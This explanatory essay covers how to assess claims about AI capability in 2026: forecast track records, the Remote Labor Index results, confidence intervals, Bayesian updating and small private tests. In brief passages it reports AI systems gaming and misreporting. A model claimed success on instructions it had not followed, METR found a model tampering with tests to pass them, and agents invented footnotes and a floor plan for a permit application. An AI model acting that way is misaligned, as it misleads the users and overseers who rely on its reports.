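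Another commenter wanted a model to extract and reformat sections of books, but it repeatedly failed to follow his numbered instructions and reported success anyway. He thought Gordon might be mistaking a model plus a patient user for an AGI. Others suggested a different model or harness, and Gordon said he gave his own agents several hundred lines of instructions. These replies don't answer the objection, because Gordon's claim was about the models, but much of his evidence was about what he could do with them.

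A third critic proposed harder tests, including whether AI could replace a junior remote worker. He argued that models were not even close to passing, since they could do only about 12 hours of human work before needing help. That figure is out of date, as METR's newest estimate is about a working week on tasks with checkable answers. But the test is still useful. When Epoch AI tried something similar in November, no model met its standard for employees.

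Gordon was right about programming. He wrote that he could delegate more to the models than he would expect of a junior engineer, and the Bun port three months later made that easy to believe. His mistake was to generalize from programming to most human tasks. In the same month, Opus 4.6 completed only about 4% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

He also admitted that he was "freaking out" and hoped to wake people up to the danger. Some readers thought such posts were bad for people's mental health, and one said that constantly repeating the message was a bad idea even if it was entirely true. That may be a good reason not to publish a post, but it isn't evidence about whether AGI has arrived. A more useful suggestion was to describe what AI could do three years ago, last year and last month. This would alarm people just as well without requiring them to agree on a definition,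 and Gordon would not lose credibility if they tried the models and were disappointed.

### "Against Credulous AI Hype"

The Effective Altruism Forum serves a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many of its members take AI risk very seriously. *Against Credulous AI Hype* accused them of treating companies' advertising as fact. Its main example was an article by the podcaster Rob Wiblin about Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking ability. Wiblin wrote that Mythos could turn a bug in the Firefox browser into a working attack 72% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.6.

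The critic pointed out that Anthropic had used a copy of Firefox without some of its defences, and that nearly all the successful attacks relied on two bugs that Mozilla had already fixed. Without those bugs, Mythos fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time. This criticism is valid, because a reader of the 72% figure would badly overestimate the danger to an ordinary Firefox user. But Mythos still did better without the two bugs than the older model did with them, which was 1%. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* found a real improvement in exploiting flaws, though the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

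The critic was less careful with evidence on the other side. The post cited an "independent analysis" in which much smaller models had found many of the same flaws. A commenter replied that AISLE, the company behind the analysis, depends commercially on the idea that harnesses matter more than the newest models. That was a reason to check the analysis, and the commenter also pointed out two problems with it. AISLE had given the small models selected pieces of code that contained the flaws, and spotting a flaw in a short excerpt is much easier than finding it in a whole browser. AISLE also had not reported how often the models raised false alarms, and a model that calls all code dangerous would catch every flaw.

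They also disagreed about why Anthropic had held Mythos back. The critic suggested that the company might be building excitement for an unfinished product before a stock market listing. The commenter thought it would be strange marketing for a company to warn business customers about its own product and publish mistakes that outsiders would struggle to find. Neither argument is conclusive. Anthropic released a model of the same class in June, with safeguards, which is consistent both with having made the model safer and with having simply finished it.

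The critic's complaints about benchmarks were mostly sound, but the commenter doubted that many people on the forum still relied on raw scores. The critic also argued that language models have fundamental limits, and noted that Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than its predecessor on a test of long documents full of distracting material. Anthropic had replied that people don't use long documents that way. That is a reasonable answer about whether the model is useful for typical work, but a weak one about whether it has general intelligence. The commenter added that prominent researchers had confidently announced such limits before and often been wrong.

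The commenter's best objection was that the post didn't specify what evidence would convince the critic that the excitement was justified. The critic had asked only for more careful research. Someone could also have asked Wiblin what evidence would make him less impressed.

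## Do people also underestimate AI?

People who dismiss claims about AI can also be wrong, and since early 2025 they have usually been further off about the speed of progress than the enthusiasts. Rob Wiblin, whose Mythos article the critic on the Effective Altruism Forum found so credulous, made the opposite mistake earlier in 2026. He published an explanation of why experts had come to expect AGI later, just as many of them were changing their minds. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin admits that the earlier piece may be "the worst-timed thing I've ever published".

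The programmer Andrej Karpathy was one of those who changed their minds. In October 2025 he called AI agents slop and thought they would take another decade to work. Two months later, after trying newer ones, he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Karpathy may have been right in October about the agents he had used, but he badly underestimated how quickly agents would improve.

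### Eighteen months of forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over 18 months, the broadest comparison of this kind. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

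Todd included his own forecasts, some of which he made for a forecasting panel in August 2025. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. AI passed that a year early, scoring 40% at the end of 2025, and had reached 94% by September 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
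| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher) | September 2026 |

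The last forecast comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked about problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, which include Navier–Stokes. OpenAI disclosed its model's Navier–Stokes proof 28 years before the survey's median date. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted this, and Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he thought AI would find it much harder to have new ideas than to solve difficult problems with known answers.

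Some people did expect too much. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Elon Musk's forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and rates it mostly false. It also lists a forecast of a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. That forecast was also wrong, but by about nine months rather than 28 years.

Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders promised in six months took between six and 18. A delay of up to a year matters little to someone thinking about the next decade, but it matters to an accounting firm that stops hiring because it expects its AI agent to be ready by the next tax season. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, also predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the speed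 they had predicted, and later raised this to 75%. At 75%, a year of predicted progress takes 16 months.

Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so his conclusion supports his earlier view, although he is open about his own misses. A bigger reservation is that the forecasters' misses are related. AI progress sped up in 2024, and forecasters didn't know whether the faster pace would last. Anyone who expected it not to last would have been too low on both mathematics and programming, so the table contains fewer separate mistakes than it seems to. Most forecasters also got one important question right. They expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there hasn't been one.

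### Forecasts that lasted a few weeks

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best AI would end the year with a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours on software tasks like METR's. The record was then about five hours, and she gave a 20% chance to a horizon above 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra, who had joined METR, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast already seemed much too conservative and that she now expected a horizon of more than 100 hours by December.

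She treated the 12 hours as a rough figure. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, but only four of them reliably. METR's November update put the strongest models at about a working week, so her January forecast was too low. But a working week is also well short of 100 hours, which suggests that people who have just been surprised can overcorrect. METR had changed its tasks by then, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

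The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts several times. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed their forecasts little and felt somewhat more confident (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

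Less than three months later, they made a much larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company would choose such an AI, with no human researchers, over a team of the world's best researchers with no AI. Previously, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

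The main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which the forecasters calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at less than 4%. They don't yet know why the model was wrong, and they warned that they wrote the update quickly and it might contain errors. METR's estimate is also very uncertain. The revised forecast shows that well-informed people were surprised, but nobody will know until 2027 or later whether the new dates are more accurate than the old ones.

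### How people come to underestimate AI

One common reason people underestimate AI is that they rely on old evidence. On 3 April, Tsipursky (2026) wrote in *Evidence The AI Jobs Crisis Is Mostly Hype for Now* that the best agent had automated only 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index, and that the leading systems were therefore "still failing on more than 97%" of such work. The 2.5% dated from October, and Opus 4.6 had since reached 4.17%. The newer figure would have supported Tsipursky's argument almost as well, since AI was still failing on nearly 96% of projects. But anyone who repeated the 2.5% in August would have understated the best result by a factor of six. The article describes the result as new evidence and doesn't say when the test took place, so its readers had no reason to look for a later one.

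Low scores can also make fast progress look slow. Todd realised that he had misread small gains on hard benchmarks. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, so if the trend continues, the next comparable step is to 8% rather than 6%. The Remote Labor Index record rose from 2.5% to 4.17% and then to 15.8%, while a second gain of the same number of points would have taken it only to about 6%. This way of reading scores works only near the bottom of the scale, because scores can't exceed 100%.

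Other people judge AI by a weaker model than the one the claim is about. A person who gets a wrong answer about a tax deduction from a free chatbot has learned very little about an agent that can read the tax code and check its own work for an hour. Even careful testers can use the wrong version by accident. When Cotra had two AI models help score her forecasts in August, one of them spent part of the conversation on its quickest setting because of a payment problem. She noticed and mentioned it in a footnote, but many users would have concluded that the model wasn't very good.

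A single failure can mislead people as much as a single success. If 1,000 people try an agent that gets 95% of tax returns right, about 50 will have a real mistake to post. Retrying the same task doesn't always help. Wiblin describes METR's rule of thumb that a model that succeeds half the time overall on a set of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. Someone who starts with a task from the last third could see the model fail ten times in a row and wrongly conclude that it can't do any work of that kind.

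People also raise their standards after AI meets them. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AI models reached the gold-medal standard, but all failed the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest. In July 2026 several systems got perfect scores. A critic who had treated the sixth problem as a sign of what AI lacked could now say that olympiad problems are only puzzles, and that real mathematicians do research. Changing their view this way may be sensible, because a test can turn out to require less than people thought, but the critic should first admit that AI passed the old test.

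Cotra handled a similar case well by showing readers both her old standard and her reason for relaxing it. In January she gave AI only a 20% chance of writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal by the end of the year. By August, AI agents had proved more than a dozen new results, but several people told her that the agents couldn't explain the results well enough to write the papers. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), she called the outcome ambiguous by her original wording but "beaten in spirit".

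### Improving fast and being good enough

Evidence that AI will improve faster than expected doesn't show that it can do a job now, though people often present it as if it did. Suppose forecasters expect an agent to get 20% of complicated tax returns right by December, and it gets 60% right. The forecasters were much too pessimistic, but an accounting firm still can't let the agent file returns unchecked.

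In August, Cotra scored ten forecasts she had made about tasks in five areas, and estimated that AI was reaching them 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. AI was well ahead of her forecasts in mathematics, but still "very clearly far from" organising a typical wedding for 100 guests, which means finding a venue within the budget, negotiating with caterers and photographers, and tracking who is coming. She wasn't even sure that AI could organise a children's birthday party from start to finish. She pointed out that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI than most of what people do at work.

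The same model can look very strong or very weak depending on how messy the work is. Wiblin reports that on GDPval's office tasks, AI graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. On AA-Briefcase, a newer test that imitates a month of work in jobs such as product management, with thousands of disorganised files, Fable completed everything in a task only about 3% of the time. Some of that gap comes from the marking, since a single missing item fails an AA-Briefcase task, and human graders might have been less generous on GDPval. Even so, someone who knew only the GDPval result would probably expect the model to do much better on AA-Briefcase.

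Wiblin also describes a café in Stockholm that the company Andon Labs put under an AI manager. The AI arranged the electricity and broadband, managed two baristas, and usually ordered enough food. It also bought 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them, and invented a floor plan for its application to put tables outside. In two months the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000. Still, earlier agents could hardly have kept a café open at all, and Wiblin says AI has gone from "catastrophic failure to mere failure" on such work.

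He thinks one of the most important open questions is whether AI's performance on messy work is catching up with its performance on tidy work or falling further behind. Nobody can tell, because there is no common scale for the two. If the gap is closing, AI's record of beating forecasts in mathematics and programming is a good guide to what will soon happen in offices. If it is widening, AI could go on beating such forecasts for years while managers still have to check its work.

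The AI Futures Project's forecast doesn't settle the second claim either. The project gave AI that can do all white-collar work a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, which implies that its forecasters don't think such AI exists yet. But the forecast is a good reason not to treat "AI can't do this job" as a lasting fact, and so is Karpathy's verdict on coding agents, which was out of date within two months.

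### Ten tasks chosen in advance

One way to stop either side from moving the standard is to agree on it beforehand. Marcus and Miles Brundage did this in their bet of 30 December 2024, which they describe in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do eight of their ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. They sorted the tasks by how good a person would have to be:

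- **Ordinary adults:** follow a new film and summarise it without spoilers or inventions; answer questions about a new novel, including what it only implies; write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts; and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- **Experts:** write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
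- **The most capable people:** write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Forrester accused Marcus of shifting to these tasks after Astra's launch, but Marcus had agreed to them 20 months earlier, before he helped write his definition of AGI. He may have chosen the stricter of two old standards, but he didn't invent a new one.

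A panel of judges will decide the bet, so no task has an official result yet. As of December 2026, AI seems closest to succeeding on the proofs. The suggested test is to translate all 20 of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. Claude Fable 5.2's agents have translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is probably harder than any of the 20 would be, but is only one proof. The Navier–Stokes proof is a strong candidate for the discovery task if the judges accept mathematics as science. Video games look promising too. Cotra reports that Claude Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours of play. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are even closer to what the task requires.

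The coding task is less certain. The Bun port was more than 50 times the required length, but an expert directed it, the agents had a working program to copy, and the result had 19 known faults. The difficulty with the briefs and biographies is reliability. A model can write a good brief, but the judges will need to read many to find out how often it cites a case that doesn't exist. AI is probably furthest from managing the books and screenplays, since in August Cotra still described AI agents' writing as poor. If AI fails at both, Brundage can win only if it succeeds at all eight other tasks.

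The bet sets a clear standard for general ability, but its result would be weak evidence of whether AI can do a particular job. Its terms allow about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of a person's work for each task, so AI could pass while costing more than any law firm would pay for a brief. The ten tasks, like the tests of paid work, leave out continuing work with clients. AI could also fail the book and screenplay tasks and still be able to prepare all of an accounting firm's tax returns.

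## How can a reader check a claim about AI ability?

Marcus and Brundage could negotiate their ten tasks and arrange for judges, but someone who reads that AI can now do accountancy usually has only a post or an article to go on. The reader can still learn a lot by asking the right questions. Starting with the quick ones saves time, because a claim that fails them is rarely worth researching further.

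1. Restate the claim so that it could be false. "AI can do taxes" might become "this agent gets at least 95% of simple returns right without help". Nobody can look for evidence against the first version. The person who made the claim should be able to accept the new wording, or the reader may end up refuting something that nobody believes.
2. Find the first-hand source, which means whoever ran the test or did the work. People drop conditions when they retell a result, and the original account is the likeliest place to find the number of tasks and the failures.
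3. Identify the exact model, the date, the scaffold, the budget and any human help. A result applies to that combination, and a customer with an older model or a smaller budget may get a different one.
4. Ask how many attempts people made and who chose which ones to show, since even an agent that usually fails will sometimes succeed.
5. Ask who graded the work and which humans they compared it with. "Human level" could refer to a specialist, an average employee or a volunteer who has never done the task before.
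6. Look for an independent evaluation, because developers choose which of their own scores to announce.
7. Look for use that lasted. People who still rely on an AI after six months have had time to meet the errors that a first trial misses, and they have kept paying for it anyway.

A model's name doesn't always identify exactly what was tested. When Claude Fable 5's safeguards made it refuse a question, Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 could answer in its place. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how this affected tests by the benchmarking companies Artificial Analysis and Vals AI, among others. Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 filled in, but much lower when testers counted refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. A customer who gets both models can reasonably use the combined score, but it isn't a score for Fable 5 alone. One model can also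 have two names. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but only Fable has the strong safeguards on hacking and biology. A hacking result for Mythos therefore doesn't show what an ordinary customer can do with Fable.

The time and money a model uses on each task can matter as much as which model it is. O’Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, cites measurements by Artificial Analysis showing that Fable 5.2 needed an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task to reach the top of that company's index. An accounting firm might gladly accept that for a complicated return, but not for a quick question from a client on the phone.

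Outsiders can also catch a model that cheats. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety newsletter *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*. A model might, for example, tamper with a test instead of fixing the program, and anyone who looked only at the score would count that as a success.

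### "1 in 6 freelance jobs"

Inbenta, a company that sells customer-service chatbots, published *AI Agents Now Automate 1 in 6 Freelance Jobs* on its website on 9 July 2026. The headline could mean that a sixth of freelancers have lost their work, that clients now give a sixth of their projects to AI, or that AI can do a sixth of a particular set of projects. The article supports only the last of these. A testable version of the claim is "AI agents, working without human help, match a professional on about 16% of freelance projects".

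A reader can find the first-hand source in about a minute, because Inbenta names the Center for AI Safety and repeats a sentence from its announcement word for word. The announcement is about the Remote Labor Index, the test built from 240 past freelance projects. The headline refers to more than one model, but the announcement shows that only Fable 5 came close to one in six. Opus 4.8 managed one in 12 and GPT-5.5 one in 16.

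Inbenta gave Fable 5's rate as 16.1%, and the Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%. The first figure came from an unfinished test. The Decoder reported at the time that Fable 5 had attempted only 218 of the 240 projects when the US government restricted access to it. A rate of 16.1% on 218 projects means 35 successes. On all 240 projects, the rate could have been anywhere from 14.6% (35 successes), if Fable 5 had failed the remaining 22, to 23.8% (57 successes), if it had passed them all.

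The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to a notice from Anthropic that Willison (2026) reposted, and the testers later completed the set. The new rate fits 38 successes out of 240 (15.83%). So Fable 5 passed three of the last 22 projects, unless the graders also changed an earlier verdict. That is close to its rate on the other 218, as expected if the missing projects were typical. The missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元.

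新智元 was more careful than Inbenta about such conditions, but its headline wrongly credited Fable 5 with 2.5 times GPT-5.5's ability to earn money. Fable 5 had completed 2.5 times as many projects, and the number of projects completed can differ a lot from the money earned. In October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects, but these accounted for only 1.2% of the money that clients had paid.

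Even a first-hand source can be out of date. *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the leaderboard run by the project's other partner, Scale Labs, lists the corrected 15.8% beside a description of the original test, which had a budget cap of $30 per project. In July the cap was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. According to the leaderboard, only 230 projects count towards the scores, because the other ten are public. But Opus 4.8's score of 8.33% matches 20 successes out of 240, and no whole number of successes out of 230 gives that score.

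The Center for AI Safety set the spending caps so that agents wouldn't run out of money on too many projects. Fable 5 got a higher cap because Anthropic charges more per token, the small piece of text companies use to measure and price a model's work. The $150 is a limit, not an average cost. A client who gave Fable 5 only $50 might have got fewer acceptable results, but the test doesn't show how many fewer.

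No human helped during the work, though a second agent criticised the drafts. The testers counted every project, so they couldn't show only the successes. But they reported no repeat runs, so nobody outside the project can tell whether Fable 5 would pass the same 38 projects again.

The graders were human, which is reassuring given how badly the automated judge did. But they knew which work was the AI's, because Scale Labs gives them the professional's work as the "reference" and the AI's as the "alternative", and this may make them stricter or more lenient. The projects also come from only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work, so "freelance jobs" is too broad a description of what was tested.

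### How exact is 15.8%?

The 240 projects are a sample, and another 240 of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different rate. Statisticians describe this uncertainty with a confidence interval. For a success rate *p* measured on *n* projects, the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.158 and *n* = 240, it is about 2.4 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either side of the measured rate, from about 11% to 20%. Wilson's formula, which is more accurate when the rate is low, gives about 12% to 21%. If researchers repeated the test many times with new projects, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate.

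Scale Labs publishes no confidence interval, so a reader has to work one out or use an online calculator. The interval is wide enough that the correction from 16.1% to 15.8% hardly matters and rounding to "one in six" was fair. But it accounts only for chance in drawing the sample. If graders were too strict, or if the projects differ from most freelance work, the true rate for freelance work in general could lie well outside it.

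### Did anyone else confirm it?

Neither the Center for AI Safety nor Scale AI developed Fable 5, so their evaluation of it was independent. But Epoch AI's benchmark reviewers mark Mazeika and colleagues' index "Not enough info". Outsiders can inspect only the ten public projects, so they have to trust the testers about the other 230.

The result also doesn't show lasting use. Clients had already bought these projects from people, and none of them hired Fable 5. If AI had taken over a sixth of freelance work, there should be signs of it on Upwork. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 freelancers there from January 2021 to March 2026. After ChatGPT came out, demand fell by about 7% for the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Education, job history and ratings also became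 less useful for predicting who would get hired, while hourly rate became more useful. Clients may be less willing to pay extra for skill when AI can supply some of it. But the data end before Fable 5's general release, so they can't confirm or refute the July result.

OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork from November 2026, reports that demand is shifting between kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. These findings may be true, but OpenAI sells AI and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers, so both companies benefit from the message that AI and freelance work complement each other.

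An accurate headline would have been "Best AI agent matches professionals on 38 of 240 past freelance projects". The first sentence could then have added that the agent was Claude Fable 5, that the test took place in mid-2026, and that the agent could spend up to $150 per project. This headline is less exciting than Inbenta's but would still have been news, since the best agent a few months earlier had matched professionals on only ten projects.

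By December the July figure of "one in six" was also far too low as a description of current AI. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% on the same index in November, against 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. If the test again covered 240 projects, 41.3% means 99 successes, with a 95% interval of about 35% to 48%. That is well above the July interval, so luck in the choice of projects can't explain the rise. The figures come from Anthropic's own comparison at the launch of Fable 5.2, so a reader should check the budget and the graders before comparing them closely with July's. Hinchcliffe expects AI to disrupt work severely but still warns against reading 41.3% as a share of the world's jobs, and the same caution applies to "one in six".

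### How far should a viral post move a belief?

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new agent is reliable, meaning that it gets at least 95% of simple tax returns right. Then a video of the agent preparing a perfect return goes viral. How much the reader should change their mind depends on how much more likely such a video is if the agent is reliable than if it isn't. An unreliable agent can also produce a good video, so the ratio is small. If the chance of seeing such a video is, say, 90% with a reliable agent and 60% with an unreliable one, the video is 1.5 times as likely if the agent is reliable.

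Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, is easiest to use with odds. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, which is a probability of 27% (0.375 / 1.375). An independent test should have much more effect. If a reliable agent would pass it 80% of the time and an unreliable one 10%, a pass multiplies the odds by eight, from 0.25 to 2, and raises the probability to 67%.

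| What the reader learns | Odds multiplied by | New probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A viral video shows a success | 1.5 | 27% |
| The agent passes an independent test | 8 | 67% |
| Both | 12 | 75% |
| The agent fails the independent test | 0.22 | 5% |

These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often unreliable agents go viral. Someone else might reasonably choose 1.2 or 2 instead of 1.5, but any plausible choice leaves the reader of a viral post far from certain.

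The calculation also shows how a feed full of similar posts can mislead people. Ten independent posts, each 1.5 times as likely to appear if the agent is reliable as if it isn't, would raise the probability that it is reliable from 20% to 94%. But if all ten posts are reactions to the same launch video, the last nine add almost nothing. The same is true of reports from ten early testers whom the company picked because they liked its last model.

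A post with more information deserves more weight. Mollick, for example, disclosed that he had used Fable 5.2 before its public launch and that its video took a single prompt, so his readers have less to guess.

### Running a small private test

Published tests rarely use the tasks a particular reader cares about. Anyone who does a job can test an AI on that job, as Anson Ho did at Epoch AI in February 2026. Ho picked three tasks that people at Epoch had done, spent 30 to 60 minutes on each trying to get an AI to do it, and judged the results by whether he would use them.

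One task was to rebuild an interactive website for Epoch's model of how AI might affect the economy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from those of the real model. A tester who checked only that the graphs appeared would have passed it. Ho could tell the numbers were wrong because Epoch already had the right ones, which is a good reason to test AI on work that people have already finished.

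He also asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article that he had already published. He let it study several recent articles from the series for their style but told it not to look at any others, so that it wouldn't find his version. He gave it about forty comments over two rounds, as colleagues would have done for him. The article was readable by the end but had so many small errors that he would rather have started again.

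The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and its newsletter, which takes a person about two hours. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text into the newsletter but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the result to more than ten thousand subscribers. It is safer to repeat this test with an account from which the agent can't make payments, or publish or delete anything that matters.

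Epoch AI published Ho's predictions along with the results. He gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding at the website task by the end of 2026, 5% at the article task and 10% at moving the article. Writing down such predictions makes it harder to claim later that one expected the result. Ho encouraged economists, lawyers and others to do the same with three of their own regular tasks. He had chosen tasks he expected to be hard for AI, so three failures didn't mean that AI was useless to him. Three successes wouldn't have meant that it could replace him either, because he would have moved on to other work.

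In the summer of 2026, a reporter at the technology newsletter Platformer tried to build an AI replacement for its editor, Casey Newton. Platformer's *How much of my boss's job can AI do?* describes how the reporter gave Claude Fable 5 almost six years of the newsletter's posts, a record of Newton's edits to the reporter's own articles, and nearly a year of the team's private chats. The reporter then had Claude compare its columns with real ones and rewrite its own guidelines. Newton accepted the finished bot's first pitch. The bot broke down partway through writing the column, but with some help it produced one that the reporter thought was pretty good.

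The bot made about one factual error every two columns. It did worse as an editor. Only about 30% of its comments were useful, compared with about 95% of Newton's. The reporter still found the comments worth having because they came quickly. A writer can dismiss a bad comment in seconds, so a 30% success rate may be good enough for editing. Finding a factual error takes longer, because somebody has to check every fact in both columns.

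These experiments were useful, but the judges knew which work came from the AI, and both had jobs that a good enough AI might threaten. The reporter admitted he or she was somewhat relieved that Claude was only a medium-quality editor. Neither experiment had enough runs to measure reliability. An accounting firm deciding whether to buy an agent can run a better test without spending much more.

The firm could begin with 30 of last year's returns, chosen at random so that simple and complicated ones appear in roughly their usual proportions. It should remove the finished versions from any folder the agent can open, and check that it is allowed to share the clients' data. Before anyone runs the agent, the partners should write down what counts as a pass, such as the correct tax due and a document to support every deduction. If they wait until they have seen the results, partners who already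 like or doubt the agent can change the standard to suit their view, for example by excusing a missing document or failing a return for its layout.

Next, somebody mixes the agent's returns with ones that employees prepared, puts them all in the same format and removes the names, so that the accountant who grades them doesn't know which are which. The firm also learns from the grades how often its employees make mistakes, which it needs to know before it can call the agent worse than a human.

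Even if the agent gets all 30 right, the result isn't conclusive, because an agent that fails 10% of the time would still have about a 4% chance of doing so (0.9^30). Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if there are no failures in *n* independent runs, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For 30 runs that limit is 10%, which would mean 30 wrong returns for a firm with 300 clients. To lower the limit to 1%, the firm would need about 300 runs without a failure.

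The runs have to be on different returns, because thirty runs on one return would show only that the agent can do that return. It also helps to repeat a few of the returns five times each, to find out whether the agent fails on the same ones every time or unpredictably.

Finally, the firm should time everything, including preparing files and correcting mistakes, because impressions can be wrong. The developers in METR's study thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. For example, an employee might need 60 minutes to prepare a return by hand. With the agent, the employee might spend 5 minutes preparing the files and 20 checking the result, with one return in five needing another 40 minutes of corrections. The average would be 33 minutes, so the agent would save nearly half the time. But if checking took 45 minutes and one return in three needed correcting, the average would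 be 63 minutes. The firm would then be slightly faster without the agent, even though the agent got two-thirds of the returns right.

The firm can keep the same returns and rerun the test when a new model comes out, as Hong did at Epoch in November with the expanded version of Ho's test.

### Evaluators worth consulting

Most people won't run their own tests, but they can easily look up results published by several organisations. These organisations measure different things, and each has some tie that a reader should know about.

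| Evaluator | What it measures | Funding and ties |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Whether AI can complete past freelance projects to a client's standard | The first is a non-profit that warns about risks from AI. The second sells data to AI developers, and Meta bought a 49% stake in it in 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Overall capability, performance on its own staff's work, and the quality of other benchmarks | A non-profit, but OpenAI paid for the creation of its FrontierMath benchmark |
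| METR | How long a task AI can complete, mostly in software, and whether AI speeds up research | A non-profit that depends on AI developers for access to unreleased models and internal data |
| ARC Prize | How efficiently AI learns unfamiliar puzzles and games | A non-profit whose co-founder François Chollet also runs an AI company |
| Artificial Analysis | Scores on a mix of benchmarks, with speed and cost | A company that sells data and benchmarking services |
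| Vals AI | Performance on professional tasks, including law, finance and tax | A company that sells evaluation services |
| SemiAnalysis | Performance in 11 technical and professional fields | A company that sells research on the AI industry |

The choice of evaluator should depend on the claim. METR's results are useful for checking a claim about programming but of little use for one about wedding planning. SemiAnalysis leaves out fields such as government and real estate because Kan and colleagues wanted to focus on work where they expect the most advanced models to matter most, so its ranking is a poor guide to the economy as a whole. Artificial Analysis is a good place to find out what a high score costs.

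None of these ties proves that a result is wrong. But if two evaluators with different funders and methods reach the same conclusion, one organisation's interests or a fault in one test is less likely to explain it. Two news articles about the same test don't count as separate confirmation.

### With only five minutes

A reader with five minutes can spend the first rewriting the claim as one sentence that could turn out to be false, and the next two finding out who ran the test, which model they tested and when, how many tasks they used, and who graded them. For "one in six freelance jobs", searching for "Remote Labor Index" is enough to find these details. The reader can spend the fourth minute looking for a newer result, since a figure from July may be badly out of date by December, and the fifth checking whether one of the evaluators above has tested the same model on similar work.

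If the reader can't find a first-hand source in that time, they should believe roughly what they believed before seeing the claim, and not repost it. If they find one, they can repeat the narrower sentence with the model's name and the date.
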